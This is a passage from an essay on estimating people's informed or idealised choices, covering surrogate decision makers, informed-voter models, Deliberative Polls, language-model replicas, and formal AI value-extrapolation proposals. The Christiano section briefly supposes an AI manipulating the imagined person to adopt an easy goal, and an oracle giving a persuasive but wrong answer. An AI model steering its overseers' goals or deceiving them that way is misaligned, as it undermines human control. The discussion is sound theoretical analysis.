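When most patients want the same thing, surrogates can often be right without being good at predicting individual choices. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered imagined strokes, and the surrogates predicted the patients' choices correctly 76.5 per cent of the time. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, they were right 96 per cent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" for every patient would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. A statistic called kappa adjusts for chance agreement. It is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. In the four stroke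 scenarios, it ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

The evidence is mixed on whether talking about treatment helps surrogates predict a patient's choices. Shalowitz and colleagues report that it made surrogates no more accurate, and that surrogates chosen by patients did no better than those assigned by law. *I Wish I Knew*, which examines older couples, describes research in which such talks made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know, but not clearly more likely to be right. But the dementia review includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were 29 per cent more accurate on average. In another study, surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. The content of the conversation may matter, since a daughter who has heard her father say he never wants to be a burden still doesn't know whether he would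 want antibiotics for pneumonia.

These studies count a guess as correct if it matches what the patient said about an imagined situation while still able to decide, because, as Shalowitz and colleagues explain, there is no way to find out what patients want once they are incapacitated. But the patient's own answer may be a poor guide to what he would choose if calm, informed and deliberating. He may have misunderstood what a ventilator does, and he answered without feeling what the illness would be like. If his wife knew about the misunderstanding and guessed what he would say without it, the researchers would mark her wrong. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, so a guess marked wrong might have matched the patient's answer a year later.

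### Predicting without knowing the patient

Shalowitz and colleagues then tested whether a simple rule could replace the relatives. They inferred from opinion surveys that most Americans want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and otherwise don't. In scenarios from the earlier studies, this rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 78.4 per cent for surrogates.

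The comparison has weaknesses. These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, which would explain why the surrogates were more accurate than their usual 68 per cent. Many of the scenarios also described the patient's chances in words, so the researchers had to treat "unlikely" and similar phrases as bad prospects. Even so, a rule that gave the same answer for every patient in the same situation was as accurate as people who had known the patients for years.

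Equal overall accuracy doesn't make relatives and a rule based on what most people want equally good for each patient. In one national survey, 75 per cent of adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a hopeless coma. A rule based on that majority is wrong about everyone who disagrees, including those who disagree for religious reasons. Relatives also make mistakes, but a devout man's daughter has a chance of predicting his choice correctly.

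In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their characteristics, values, experiences and treatment preferences, then use a statistical model to estimate what an incapacitated patient would probably choose. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* reports the objection that a patient's treatment should be guided by her own values rather than by her age, race and income.

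Brian Earp and colleagues responded by proposing a personalised predictor, a language model that would be trained on material such as the patient's social media posts. In theory it could distinguish the devout man from his neighbours. But *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, his group's 2026 reply to the predictor's critics, still describes what it would do "if realized". Whether hospitals should use it is already being debated, but no one has measured how often it would be right.

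### Estimating how informed voters would vote

Political scientists have tried to estimate informed choices without informing anyone. In *Uninformed votes* (1996), Larry Bartels used surveys from six American presidential elections, from 1972 to 1992, which recorded people's votes, backgrounds and knowledge of politics. The method works as follows:

1. Give each voter an information score *w*, from 0 for the least informed to 1 for the best informed.
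2. Estimate how strongly each part of a person's background, such as age, income or religion, is associated with voting for a candidate. Do this with one set of weights for fully informed voters and another for uninformed voters.
3. For each voter, multiply the parts of her background by the informed weights and add them up to get *I*. Do the same with the uninformed weights to get *U*.
4. Her estimated probability of voting for the candidate is Φ(*wI* + (1 − *w*)*U*), where Φ is a function that turns any number into a probability.
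5. Keep her background the same but set *w* to 1. This gives Φ(*I*), the estimated probability that she would vote for the candidate if she were fully informed.

Suppose 70 per cent of well-informed nurses in their forties vote for a candidate, but only 50 per cent of poorly informed nurses with the same background do. The method estimates that each poorly informed nurse would have a 70 per cent chance of voting for him if she were well informed.

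Bartels estimated that the average voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what it would have been with full information. The errors didn't all cancel out across the country. Presidents seeking re-election did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels describes actual choices as about halfway between informed choices and coin flips.

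Researchers who extended his model to include whether people vote at all got a less dramatic result. More knowledge mainly raised turnout and strengthened existing leanings, and the few changed votes largely cancelled out. The same kind of estimate suggests that the public looks more progressive on some policy issues, and more conservative on others, than it would if everyone were well informed.

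All these estimates assume that informed and uninformed people with the same recorded background are otherwise alike. This is hard to believe of the nurses. One may follow politics because her father was a union organiser who argued about it every evening, and she may vote as she does for the same reason. The method would attribute her vote to her knowledge and predict that her colleague would vote the same way after reading the newspapers. Preferences can also lead people to become informed, since someone who admires a candidate has more reason to read about him. Adding more questions to the survey helps, but no survey covers everything that leads people to follow politics.

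"Fully informed" in this method also means only as informed as the best-informed people in the survey, who fall far short of even Brandt's standard. Nobody can check the estimate, because the nurse never gets the information. To find out what effect information has, researchers have to decide at random who receives it. The informed and uninformed groups should then be alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure.

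### Polls that inform people first

The political scientist James Fishkin developed Deliberative Polling in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if people knew more about an issue and had time to consider it. Researchers interview a random sample of citizens and invite them to spend a weekend together. Those who accept receive briefing materials that set out the main arguments on each side. They discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators and question experts who disagree with one another. At the end, they answer the interview questions again.

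Average opinion shifted by a statistically significant amount on 34 of 50 measures across seven of these polls, according to *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010). But an average can stay the same when participants move in opposite directions, so these figures may understate how much individuals change. They also give a helper little basis for predicting which way a particular person would move.

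The clearest evidence about order comes from that paper's main experiment. In March 2002, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues brought residents of the New Haven area in Connecticut together to discuss whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. The researchers randomly assigned 64 people to discuss the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing that afternoon, and 68 people to do the reverse. Everyone answered the questionnaire at the first interview, after the Saturday morning session and at the end of the weekend.

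The table gives average support, on a scale from −1 to 1, for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing over leaving each town in control of its own revenue.

| Group | First interview | After the first session | End of the weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed revenue sharing first | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Discussed the airport first | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |

After the first session, only the group that had discussed revenue sharing had changed its mind about it. The researchers had assigned the groups at random, so this is a kind of evidence that the regression method lacks. The share of correct answers to two factual questions about revenue sharing rose from 24 to 64 per cent in the group that had discussed it, but only from 27 to 34 per cent in the other.

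By the end of the weekend, the two groups held almost the same average opinion on one measure of revenue sharing. They ended further apart on a second measure and on the airport, but the differences in how far they had moved were small enough to be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring about path dependence. But it doesn't test Ines's problem, because both groups heard the facts about revenue sharing in much the same way and differed only in whether the airport came before or after them. Everyone also discussed both topics again on Sunday morning, which may have brought the groups closer. And the order could have changed many individuals' final opinions while leaving the averages similar.

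Opinions about the airport changed less, and Farrar and colleagues think this is because people had already heard a lot about it. In the year before the poll, the region's main newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport and mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. They add that on a well-known issue, people can already be near the view they would hold with full information, or stuck far from it. So if a helper gives someone new facts and her view doesn't change, she may have already understood the issue, or she may need much longer than a weekend to reach her informed view.

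Some evidence suggests that deliberation has lasting effects. America in One Room, a national Deliberative Poll in 2019, brought together more than 500 registered voters (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*). About a year later, participants differed from a control group in how they intended to vote and how they actually voted. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* attributes this to greater political engagement. This doesn't show that people kept the opinions they had reached that weekend. If someone's considered view had faded by the next summer, a helper would have to decide whether to act on that view or the person's current one.

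A much shorter conversation can partly predict these shifts. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six language models. Most discussed policy proposals that earlier Deliberative Polls had covered, while a control group discussed travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and across 65 proposals they tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls' weekend deliberations had. The travel conversations showed no such pattern.

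The match was incomplete because the Deliberative Polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 on a ten-point scale, while the conversations with language models left it almost unchanged. People in the polls had met opponents and listened to them, which may explain the difference. A helper who used a ten-minute chat in place of deliberation might therefore predict which way the public would lean but miss the people who would have moved towards the other side.

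### Language-model replicas of individuals

Some researchers try to predict individuals by building a replica, or digital twin, of each one. They give a language model extensive information about a person and ask it to answer as that person would. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built replicas of 1,052 American adults. They have since repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants also completed surveys and played economic games for real money, then did both again two weeks later.

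The replicas then predicted answers they hadn't seen from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes.

| Method of predicting a person's answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Giving everyone the commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Replica with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Replica with the interview | 69.4% |
| Replica with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
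| Using the person's own answers from two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often report accuracy as a share of how consistently people repeat their own answers. On that measure, the best of these replicas score about 92 per cent, but giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75 per cent. It is therefore fairer to say that the replicas covered two-thirds of the distance between knowing nothing about the individual and matching the person's answers as well as their own second attempt does.

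The replicas did worse at predicting what people would do with money. In the economic games, the best-informed replicas missed people's choices by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than the 0.28 error from predicting the average choice for everyone. The replicas stayed too close to the choices that would earn the most, and hours of interviews didn't correct this.

Answers to questions on unfamiliar subjects are even harder to predict. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 studies with people who had already answered more than 500 questions about themselves. They compared these people with language-model replicas built from the earlier answers on 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring by algorithm and willingness to share a news article. The replicas' accuracy, measured by how close their answers came to the person's, was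 0.748 out of 1. Accuracy was 0.746 for replicas given only 14 demographic facts and 0.734 for a model given no information about the person.

The extra information did raise the average correlation between people and their replicas from 0.145 to 0.197, so the replicas became slightly better at predicting who would score higher than whom. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen without better accuracy. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Replicas that answer 3 for both are off by one point each time, and so are replicas that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

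The two sets of results probably differ for several reasons, including the models used and how closely the questions matched the information the replicas already had. In Park and colleagues' study, the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the survey questions and gave some basis for inferring another four in ten. Predicting an informed choice is more like Peng and colleagues' task, because the person has never been in that position. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality tests. Its replicas often had low average errors because they stayed close to typical scores, but they captured what was distinctive about a person in only a few cases.

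Peng and colleagues found that the replicas' answers tended to show more factual knowledge and more careful reasoning than their human counterparts' answers did. But the replicas' answers were also closer to those of a model with no information about the person than to the person's own. They expressed more trust in other people and more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. If Nadia's replica gave a wiser answer than Nadia, both the wisdom and the values in it might come from the model, and a helper could mistake the answer for what Nadia herself would choose if she were calm, informed and deliberating.

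Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, come closest to testing whether replicas can predict what people think after deliberating. They used a 2017 Deliberative Poll in South Korea on whether to build two nuclear reactors. They built replicas from the records of 498 real respondents, had the replicas deliberate, and compared the results with the panel's surveys. The replicas didn't match the panel's opinions at the start or reproduce how those opinions changed.

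Other experiments by the same researchers suggest why a convincing discussion can mislead. Groups of six simulated Koreans debated policy questions for three rounds, and between 35 and 50 per cent of them changed sides. They gave reasons, replied to each other and were mostly polite. But in five of the six models tested, the groups ended up with nearly the same split of opinion when each member argued without seeing what the others had written. A one-line reminder of their starting position made them change sides much less often. So the simulated people often changed sides for reasons that had little to do with anyone's arguments.

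### Registering predictions before informing people

Except for the Korean comparison, these tests of relatives and replicas compare predictions with what people say now, when they may still be misinformed or in a hurry. A helper with a perfect score would therefore also predict people's mistakes, such as Fred's choice of box A. The Deliberative Polls do inform people, but they were designed to measure public opinion, and nobody had to predict what each participant would conclude.

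A better study would combine the two. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people with worn knees who must soon choose between an operation and a long course of exercise. Each patient gives a first answer and a long interview. The predictors could include the patient herself, her husband, a statistical model and a language-model replica of her. Before she learns more, each predictor registers two predictions: what she will choose if the researchers simply ask again in a month, and what she will choose after a month with good information and time to think.

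The researchers then randomly choose half of the patients to receive a balanced briefing, meetings with a surgeon and a physiotherapist who disagree, and a month to consider. Those patients make their choice after a night's sleep, on a day when the pain is no worse than usual. The other half just answer the question again a month later. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Prediction | Correct for patients who were only asked again | Correct for patients who were informed |
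|---|---|---|
| The commonest choice in each half | 58% | 61% |
| The same choice as the first time | 85% | 65% |
| The replica's prediction | 83% | 64% |
| The husband's or wife's prediction | 75% | 72% |

The first column shows that the replica predicts uninformed answers better than the spouse does, and most existing tests would measure only this. The spouse is the best predictor of informed choices, shown in the second column, where the replica does no better than assuming that nobody changes their mind. A helper who wants to know what a patient would choose if informed should therefore ask the spouse.

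The researchers could also measure path dependence by telling half of the informed patients about the risks of surgery first and the other half about the benefits first. Suppose that 50 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other choose the operation. Because the order was assigned at random, it must have determined the choice of roughly 10 per cent of patients, or more if it moved some towards surgery and others away from it. A predictor who doesn't know the order can't be sure what those patients will choose. If they were all divided 60–40, as Ines was, even the best possible prediction would be right about them only 60 per cent of the time.

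Asking everyone again after six months would show which choices last, though by then some patients would be judging an operation they had already had. A third group that received time but no briefing would help separate the effect of information from the effect of waiting. The briefing would be harder to get right, because whoever writes it decides which facts are relevant and how vividly to describe them. Researchers could ask supporters and opponents of surgery to write separate versions, and check whether the same predictor was still the most accurate.

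Such a study would be easiest to run on people who least need their choices predicted. Patients with bad knees can read a briefing and change their minds, whereas the decision about the Korean reactors needed a whole panel, and an unconscious patient can't be briefed at all. A hospital that wanted to use the most accurate predictor for an unconscious patient would have to assume that it worked as well for her as for people who could answer for themselves.

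## Procedures proposed for AI systems

Some AI researchers have tried to specify a calculation whose result would be a person's volition, even if nobody had ever gone through the deliberation it describes. This differs from a hospital's predictor, which is trained on data from patients who were able to answer. Most of the proposals assume far more computing power, or far more knowledge of the brain, than anyone has. They are still worth studying because writing down a calculation requires choices that the words "calm, informed and deliberating" leave open.

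### Yudkowsky's dynamic

Yudkowsky calls his procedure a dynamic. The AI starts with a complete readout of Fred's brain, or an approximate model of his mind, and whatever else it knows, such as which box holds the diamond. It then does "something complicated" and produces an account of what Fred would want. Yudkowsky expects programmers to choose the procedure and teach it to an AI that is already generally intelligent, rather than write the complicated part as an ordinary program.

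Yudkowsky describes how the AI should change its model of Fred. It gives the modeled Fred the facts he is missing, which is enough in the diamond example. It also lets him think for longer, or better. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would prefer a method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. The AI makes the modeled Fred more like the person he wishes he were, which reduces his hatred of Steve. It also models him as living among other people, because Yudkowsky doesn't want the wishes of someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell.

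People's extrapolated wishes can replace the first version, so it doesn't have to be perfect. But it must work well enough to find out what people would want in its place. Yudkowsky allows that different starting versions might lead to different final ones. A version that gave too much weight to Fred's hopes for himself could select a successor with the same fault.

His main safeguard is that an AI facing too much spread or muddle calls a programmer or shuts down instead of guessing. It should do the same if it learns to predict people well and then predicts that they would object to being predicted by a machine without a soul. The rule does not guard against confident mistakes. For example, a dynamic that replaced Fred with a potted plant would never call a programmer if the plant's leaves always waved the same way.

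Yudkowsky dated the text May 2004. Two days later, he realised that he had confused a procedure for asking people what future they want with a description of a pleasant future to live in. His rules about how much agreement an AI needs before it acts, including the one that makes it slower to promote cheesecake than to protect it, became optional. He left the old version in the text to show that he was still working things out.

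### A person deliberating in an imagined environment

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define such a goal precisely. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving a machine a way of finding its goal instead of the goal itself. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the idea, outlines the proposal in two steps:

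1. Make a mathematical model of one person's brain.
2. Specify an environment in which the modelled person spends centuries thinking about what is good.

The AI's goal is then whatever utility function the person settles on, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. The post compares this to defining a number as the count of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. The definition fixes the number, even though nobody could count the primes. Similarly, the AI could estimate how the centuries would end without running through them, much as people can guess what they will think tomorrow. A defender of the proposal makes this point in the discussion of *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, another critical post.

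The same defender describes one way to get the model of the brain. A person produces a very long string of data, and the AI looks for the program most likely to have generated it. That program should behave much like the person. It is unclear how to separate the person from the rest of the world, which also helped to produce the data. But the method doesn't have to divide the person into goals and errors, so it avoids the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. However, the modelled person still has all of the real person's biases while deliberating.

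Building the model also involves decisions about values. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger, which makes people less generous and less able to think. Leaving it out seems reasonable for that reason, but knowing what hunger is like is part of why people sympathise with the hungry. Perhaps the modelled person should feel hunger but make no decisions while hungry. Someone who thinks best on a walk, or lying face down on a couch, might need those sensations too. Any of these decisions could change the conclusion the modelled person reaches after centuries of thought, as could the decision about when to stop. The post objects that the proposal replaces the question "what is right and wrong?" with "how long do we run the simulation?", about which nobody has useful intuitions.

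*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers it too risky to stake the future on the person reaching the right answer, though it accepts that the answer might be so clear that almost anyone would eventually reach it. If the person settled on a function that was only roughly right, an AI that pursued it as hard as possible could produce a very different world from the one the person wanted.

*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that the proposal leaves the main work to an imaginary person. Researchers who wanted an AI to serve the interests of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, would start by studying how the worm makes decisions. The post argues that they should do the same for humans, then work out how human decision-making would improve itself by its own standards. The proposal's defender replied that nobody yet had a workable way of doing this directly. That reply is fair, and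 Fred might find a way if he had centuries to work on it. But he would have to be clever enough to begin with, and to stay sane in conditions that no human has experienced.

The AI might also influence its own goal. If the imagined person tried to predict what the AI would do with each possible goal, the AI's behaviour would affect which goal the person chose. The AI could then gain by behaving in ways that led the person to choose an easy goal, just as it would gain by making its programmer want iron atoms. The designers could forbid the person to consider the AI at all, but the person would then choose a goal without knowing how the AI would pursue it.

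Christiano claims only that the formalisation was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He doesn't think it is an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

### Predicting considered judgment

Christiano's later construction, in Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, stays closer to a real person. Suppose Ines has a few days to answer a question. She can write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. She also has an oracle, J, which immediately answers any other question she puts to it. Let R(*Q*, J) be the answer she gives to question *Q* after using J. The oracle reflects her considered judgment if, for every question,

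J(*Q*) = R(*Q*, J).

J then already gives the answer she would reach with its help, so further reflection of the same kind changes nothing. A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that at least one such oracle exists, as long as its answers can be partly random, but not that there is only one.

Chess shows how the definition can produce knowledge even though it looks circular. Suppose someone asks Ines whether white can win from a certain position. For each move white could make, she asks J whether white can win from the resulting position. J's answer is the one Ines would give by the same method, so it depends on later positions, and so on until checkmate, where she can see the result. If she handles each small step correctly, including games that repeat positions, her first answer is also correct, even though no human could examine so many positions. When she considers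 Toronto, she can ask J how her mother would manage or what she has overlooked, but those questions don't end in anything as clear as checkmate.

To approximate J with a machine, Christiano assumes a very good program, Predict, that reads a sequence of entries and predicts the next one. The machine keeps a log of questions, each followed by Ines's answer, and works as follows:

1. Someone asks the machine a question. The machine imagines adding it to the log and predicts what comes next. That prediction is J's answer.
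2. In 99 per cent of cases, the machine does nothing more.
3. In the other 1 per cent, it also generates a random training question.
4. The real Ines spends a few days answering the training question. She can consult J, which now means running Predict.
5. The machine adds the training question and her answer to the log.

If Predict is perfect, J always gives the answer that Ines would give with J's help, as the definition requires, but the procedure can fail badly if Predict is only very good. The training questions are random strings, almost all of them gibberish, so Predict could be right about 99.999 per cent of them and wrong about every question that makes sense. Ines might also behave oddly if a supposedly random string turned out to be a sensible question about the methods of science.

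In Christiano's second version, Predict also learns which questions tend to come up, and the training questions come from its own predictions. After each training session, the machine tosses a coin to decide whether to log the training question with Ines's answer or only one of the questions that J had to answer along the way. A 0 or a 1 before each entry indicates which kind follows. Predict is therefore trained on the same kinds of question that it will have to answer.

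Some oracles could satisfy the equation and still be useless. Christiano imagines an answer that spreads like a virus, because anyone who reads it gives it as their own answer to whatever they were asked. If J returns this answer, Ines reads it and returns it too, so the equation holds. He thinks anything so extreme is unlikely, but a search through every possible argument could well find one that was persuasive and wrong. Ines can ask J whether an answer would mislead her before she reads it. J might be wrong about that too, so such checks help only if they remove more errors than they introduce.

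Ines also has to be able to use the oracle well. Christiano concedes that a four-year-old with such an oracle would still have worthless opinions about political economy. He hopes adults are different because they know to ask how they should approach a question. The construction doesn't ensure that Ines is calm, either. If she answered the training questions during a miserable month, Predict would learn to answer as she does when she is miserable.

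In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano suggests asking the reflective person to judge possible actions instead of whole possible worlds. Worlds are so vast that Ines might have to become a very different person to compare them, whereas most actions are familiar. The AI doesn't need to know her verdict, because it can choose the action with the highest expected score. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that Ines would score the sale of her flat at 10, and a 30 per cent chance that she would score it at −100. The expected score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100) = −23. If she would certainly score finding a tenant at 5, the AI finds a tenant. It is cautious here without a special rule telling it to stop, but only because it estimates its own uncertainty realistically.

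Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* sets out mathematically a later proposal that builds on a real event. Someone receives a question on a computer and later records an answer. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the question had been different. This keeps the imagined person close to a real one, but it relies on the same kind of counterfactual that was hard to settle in Ines's case.

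### Computing a person's own standards

In the MetaEthical.AI project, June Ku tries to state mathematically what Christiano leaves the imagined person to discover. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including every adult human brain. The AI first looks for a decision procedure that matches the causal processes in a person's brain, describes the person's behaviour briefly, and portrays the person as being as sensible as possible. It then works out what the person's thoughts are about, starting from their sensations.

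Armstrong and Mindermann showed that favoring the shortest explanation of a person's behavior isn't enough to separate their goals from their mistakes. Ku's procedure also considers how well an explanation matches the brain's processes, which is the kind of evidence that would show whether Alice called Bob's bet to win his money or to seduce him. The procedure requires the explanation to portray people as sensible, a normative assumption that Ku states openly.

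The AI then calculates the person's "rational utility function". *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* defines this as the function that the person's decision procedure would arrive at if it made better decisions "while avoiding unrelated distortions of value". These are decisions about what to value and how to decide, not about what to do. Bob, for example, opposes abortion but rejects the influence of his religious upbringing. The AI would be better than Bob at applying his own standards for changing his mind, and would keep his upbringing from interfering. It wouldn't have to simulate Bob for centuries, during which he could go mad or drift into different values.

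One reader asked how anyone could identify or measure unrelated distortions without already knowing what the person values. Ku's approach is to follow the changes that come from the person's own decisions about what to value. This works for Bob, who has a clear opinion about his upbringing. But the man who disowns his love for other men also has a clear opinion, so the AI might remove that love as a distortion.

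If Ines's helper could use each of these procedures to decide about Toronto, they would go wrong in different ways.

| Procedure | What the helper supplies | What the helper learns | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's dynamic | A model of her mind | What she would want if she knew more, thought better and were more who she wishes to be | It extrapolates her badly but confidently, so it never stops to ask. |
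| Christiano's 2012 formalisation | A model of her brain and an imagined environment | How she would score each outcome after centuries of thought | The centuries change what she cares about. |
| Considered judgment | A predictor and some of her real answers | What she would say after a few days with the oracle | She and the oracle agree on a persuasive mistake. |
| MetaEthical.AI | A complete causal model of her and the world | What she would value by her own standards | Her standards don't settle how to weigh her mother against her career. |

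### What developers ask of current systems

Companies that build AI assistants write guidance in ordinary language and train their models to follow it, rather than using any of these calculations. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider the aims behind them. A user who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices. If Claude thinks the user's preferred fix is unwise, it can object but should respect the user's choice.

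The constitution applies a similar counterfactual test to reliance on Claude, which it treats as acceptable if the person would endorse it "on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, while someone else may be trying to learn and would later regret having the work done for them. The constitution also treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. That would count against the sister who invents an order from the Secret Service, whatever her brother's idealised self might want.

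OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, similarly asks the assistant to follow explicit instructions and address what the user evidently meant, without overstepping. These are short-distance judgments in Yudkowsky's sense, since the user would usually agree as soon as someone explained them. The assistant bases them on the conversation and its training, and can check them by asking the user. No one can check in this way what a person would want after centuries of deliberation. But a user who has never thought about becoming dependent may not know what they would endorse, and may not complain if the assistant guesses wrong.

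In a 2020 paper comparing possible goals for AI, Gabriel sees why a developer might aim for informed preferences, meaning what people would want if they were rational and well informed. An AI that acted on these preferences would avoid many of the mistakes that come from following people's instructions or copying their behaviour. Gabriel also sees two difficulties. Someone has to decide how to correct people's actual preferences, and that decision depends on values. And a rational, well-informed person may still want to do harm, as Railton and Harsanyi both allowed. He ends up favouring principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, which would limit what a cruel user can get but leave open what a harmless user wants.

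### Roles and richer descriptions of value

Some researchers think even idealised preferences are the wrong starting point. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that most alignment methods share assumptions about preferences. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, assumes that a single reward function represents their preferences well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard preferences as products of people's values and reasons, which such a function leaves out. They propose that an AI should instead meet standards appropriate to its social role, negotiated by the people it affects.

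An assistant that handles Nadia's email would then not need to work out what a calm and fully informed Nadia would choose. People might agree that any such assistant should ask for confirmation before sending an angry message to a whole team, and it could follow that rule without knowing about the manager's mistake over the date. But if Nadia confirms, the assistant sends the email, and she still doesn't know what her colleague was told. The rule could also require the assistant to point out missing information, but the assistant would then need to judge which information mattered to her.

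*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls for "thick" models of value, which would record more than how a person ranks options. They would distinguish lasting values from passing preferences and represent the social setting in which people choose. An ordinary record of Ines's choices might show only that she picked Toronto when asked. A thicker record could include her wish to do serious chemistry and her belief that a daughter should be there when her mother needs her. If the school in Toronto closed its laboratory, a helper with the thicker record would have some idea why she might change her mind.

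Whoever writes that record would have to separate Ines's lasting values from her passing ones, and her answers may depend on when and how they ask. Even an accurate record might list the chemistry and her mother without showing which matters more. The helper could then explain the conflict to her, but would have no basis for resolving it on her behalf.

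## Why the answer should count, and when it may override the person

Suppose a helper has correctly worked out what Fred would choose if he were calm, informed and deliberating. Fred hasn't chosen it, and he may be asking for something else. The helper needs a reason to give that hypothetical choice any weight, and a much stronger reason to act on it over Fred's objections.

### A watch that makes the time

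In a 2005 article called *Why Idealize?*, the philosopher David Enoch argued that many theorists who rely on an imagined chooser have no good reason to do so. His targets include subjectivism about well-being, the view that things are good for a person because she wants them. Most subjectivists count only the wants she would have under idealising conditions. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, summarises the argument before answering it. It runs roughly as follows:

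1. People charge a watch's battery and clean its mechanism because they want it to show the right time, and the time doesn't depend on the watch.
2. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be right, and nobody would have this reason to improve the watch.
3. According to subjectivists, a person's wants make things good for her. They don't track a goodness that was there already.
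4. So subjectivists can't idealise her wants for the reason that people repair watches.
5. The other reasons that subjectivists have offered fail too.
6. So they must either count her wants as they are, or admit that something other than her wants makes things good for her.

Counting her wants as they are gives hopeless results, since it would then be good for the thirsty man to drink the poison.

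Enoch supports the fifth step by going through the alternatives. One is that idealised wants give the right answers. He grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that people could construct many theories to fit a list of right answers, so a theory needs something else to recommend it. Lewis suggested another, that people already reason this way, because someone unsure whether a thing would be good for her tries to imagine it more fully. Enoch thinks she does this because she assumes, rightly or wrongly, that there is already an answer to find.

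He makes one exception, for subjectivists who say that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer idealised wants as a replacement that keeps the useful parts of that thinking. Sobel points out that Brandt, Lewis and Railton all presented their theories in this spirit, so the exception covers much of the field.

The argument does little to weaken the evidential reading of volition. Fred's existing want for the diamond can correspond to the time in the analogy, and knowing the fact about box B makes his imagined choice a more reliable sign of that want. On the defining reading, there is no separate want for his imagined choice to indicate, so better information can't make the choice a more reliable sign of one.

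Donald Hubin, another philosopher, holds a view close to the evidential reading. He counts only what a person actually wants for its own sake. If getting something disappoints her, he takes that as a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. Enoch objects that Hubin still has to explain why only those wants count. Enoch thinks subjectivists should start by counting every actual want, because they hope to connect a person's good to her as she really is. Sobel finds this self-defeating because it includes the craving that the smoker curses as he lights up, and counting that craving does little to connect his good to him.

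### Wanting a thing as it really is

Sobel's own reason for idealising starts from wants that rest on false beliefs. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Sobel allows that she does want to marry him, but she is attracted to the marriage she falsely imagines. If she knew what the marriage would be like and still wanted it, her want would be more genuinely for that marriage. Sobel thinks a subjectivist can give informed wants like this special authority without assuming that anything is good independently of what people want.

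Sobel compares this to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order. These precautions serve only to give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and the testers can take them without any opinion about which one she ought to prefer. Sobel adds that anyone who wanted to rig the result would be unlikely to choose full information as the method, since critics complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want.

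This reply concedes a lot. Sobel accepts Enoch's claim that idealising is an attempt to get existing facts into view. He denies only that they are facts about what is good, since he takes them to be facts about what each option would be like. He also accepts that an idealisation loses this support if it can't forecast accurately, and his own earlier work argued that nobody could forecast every possible life. He leaves that problem for later.

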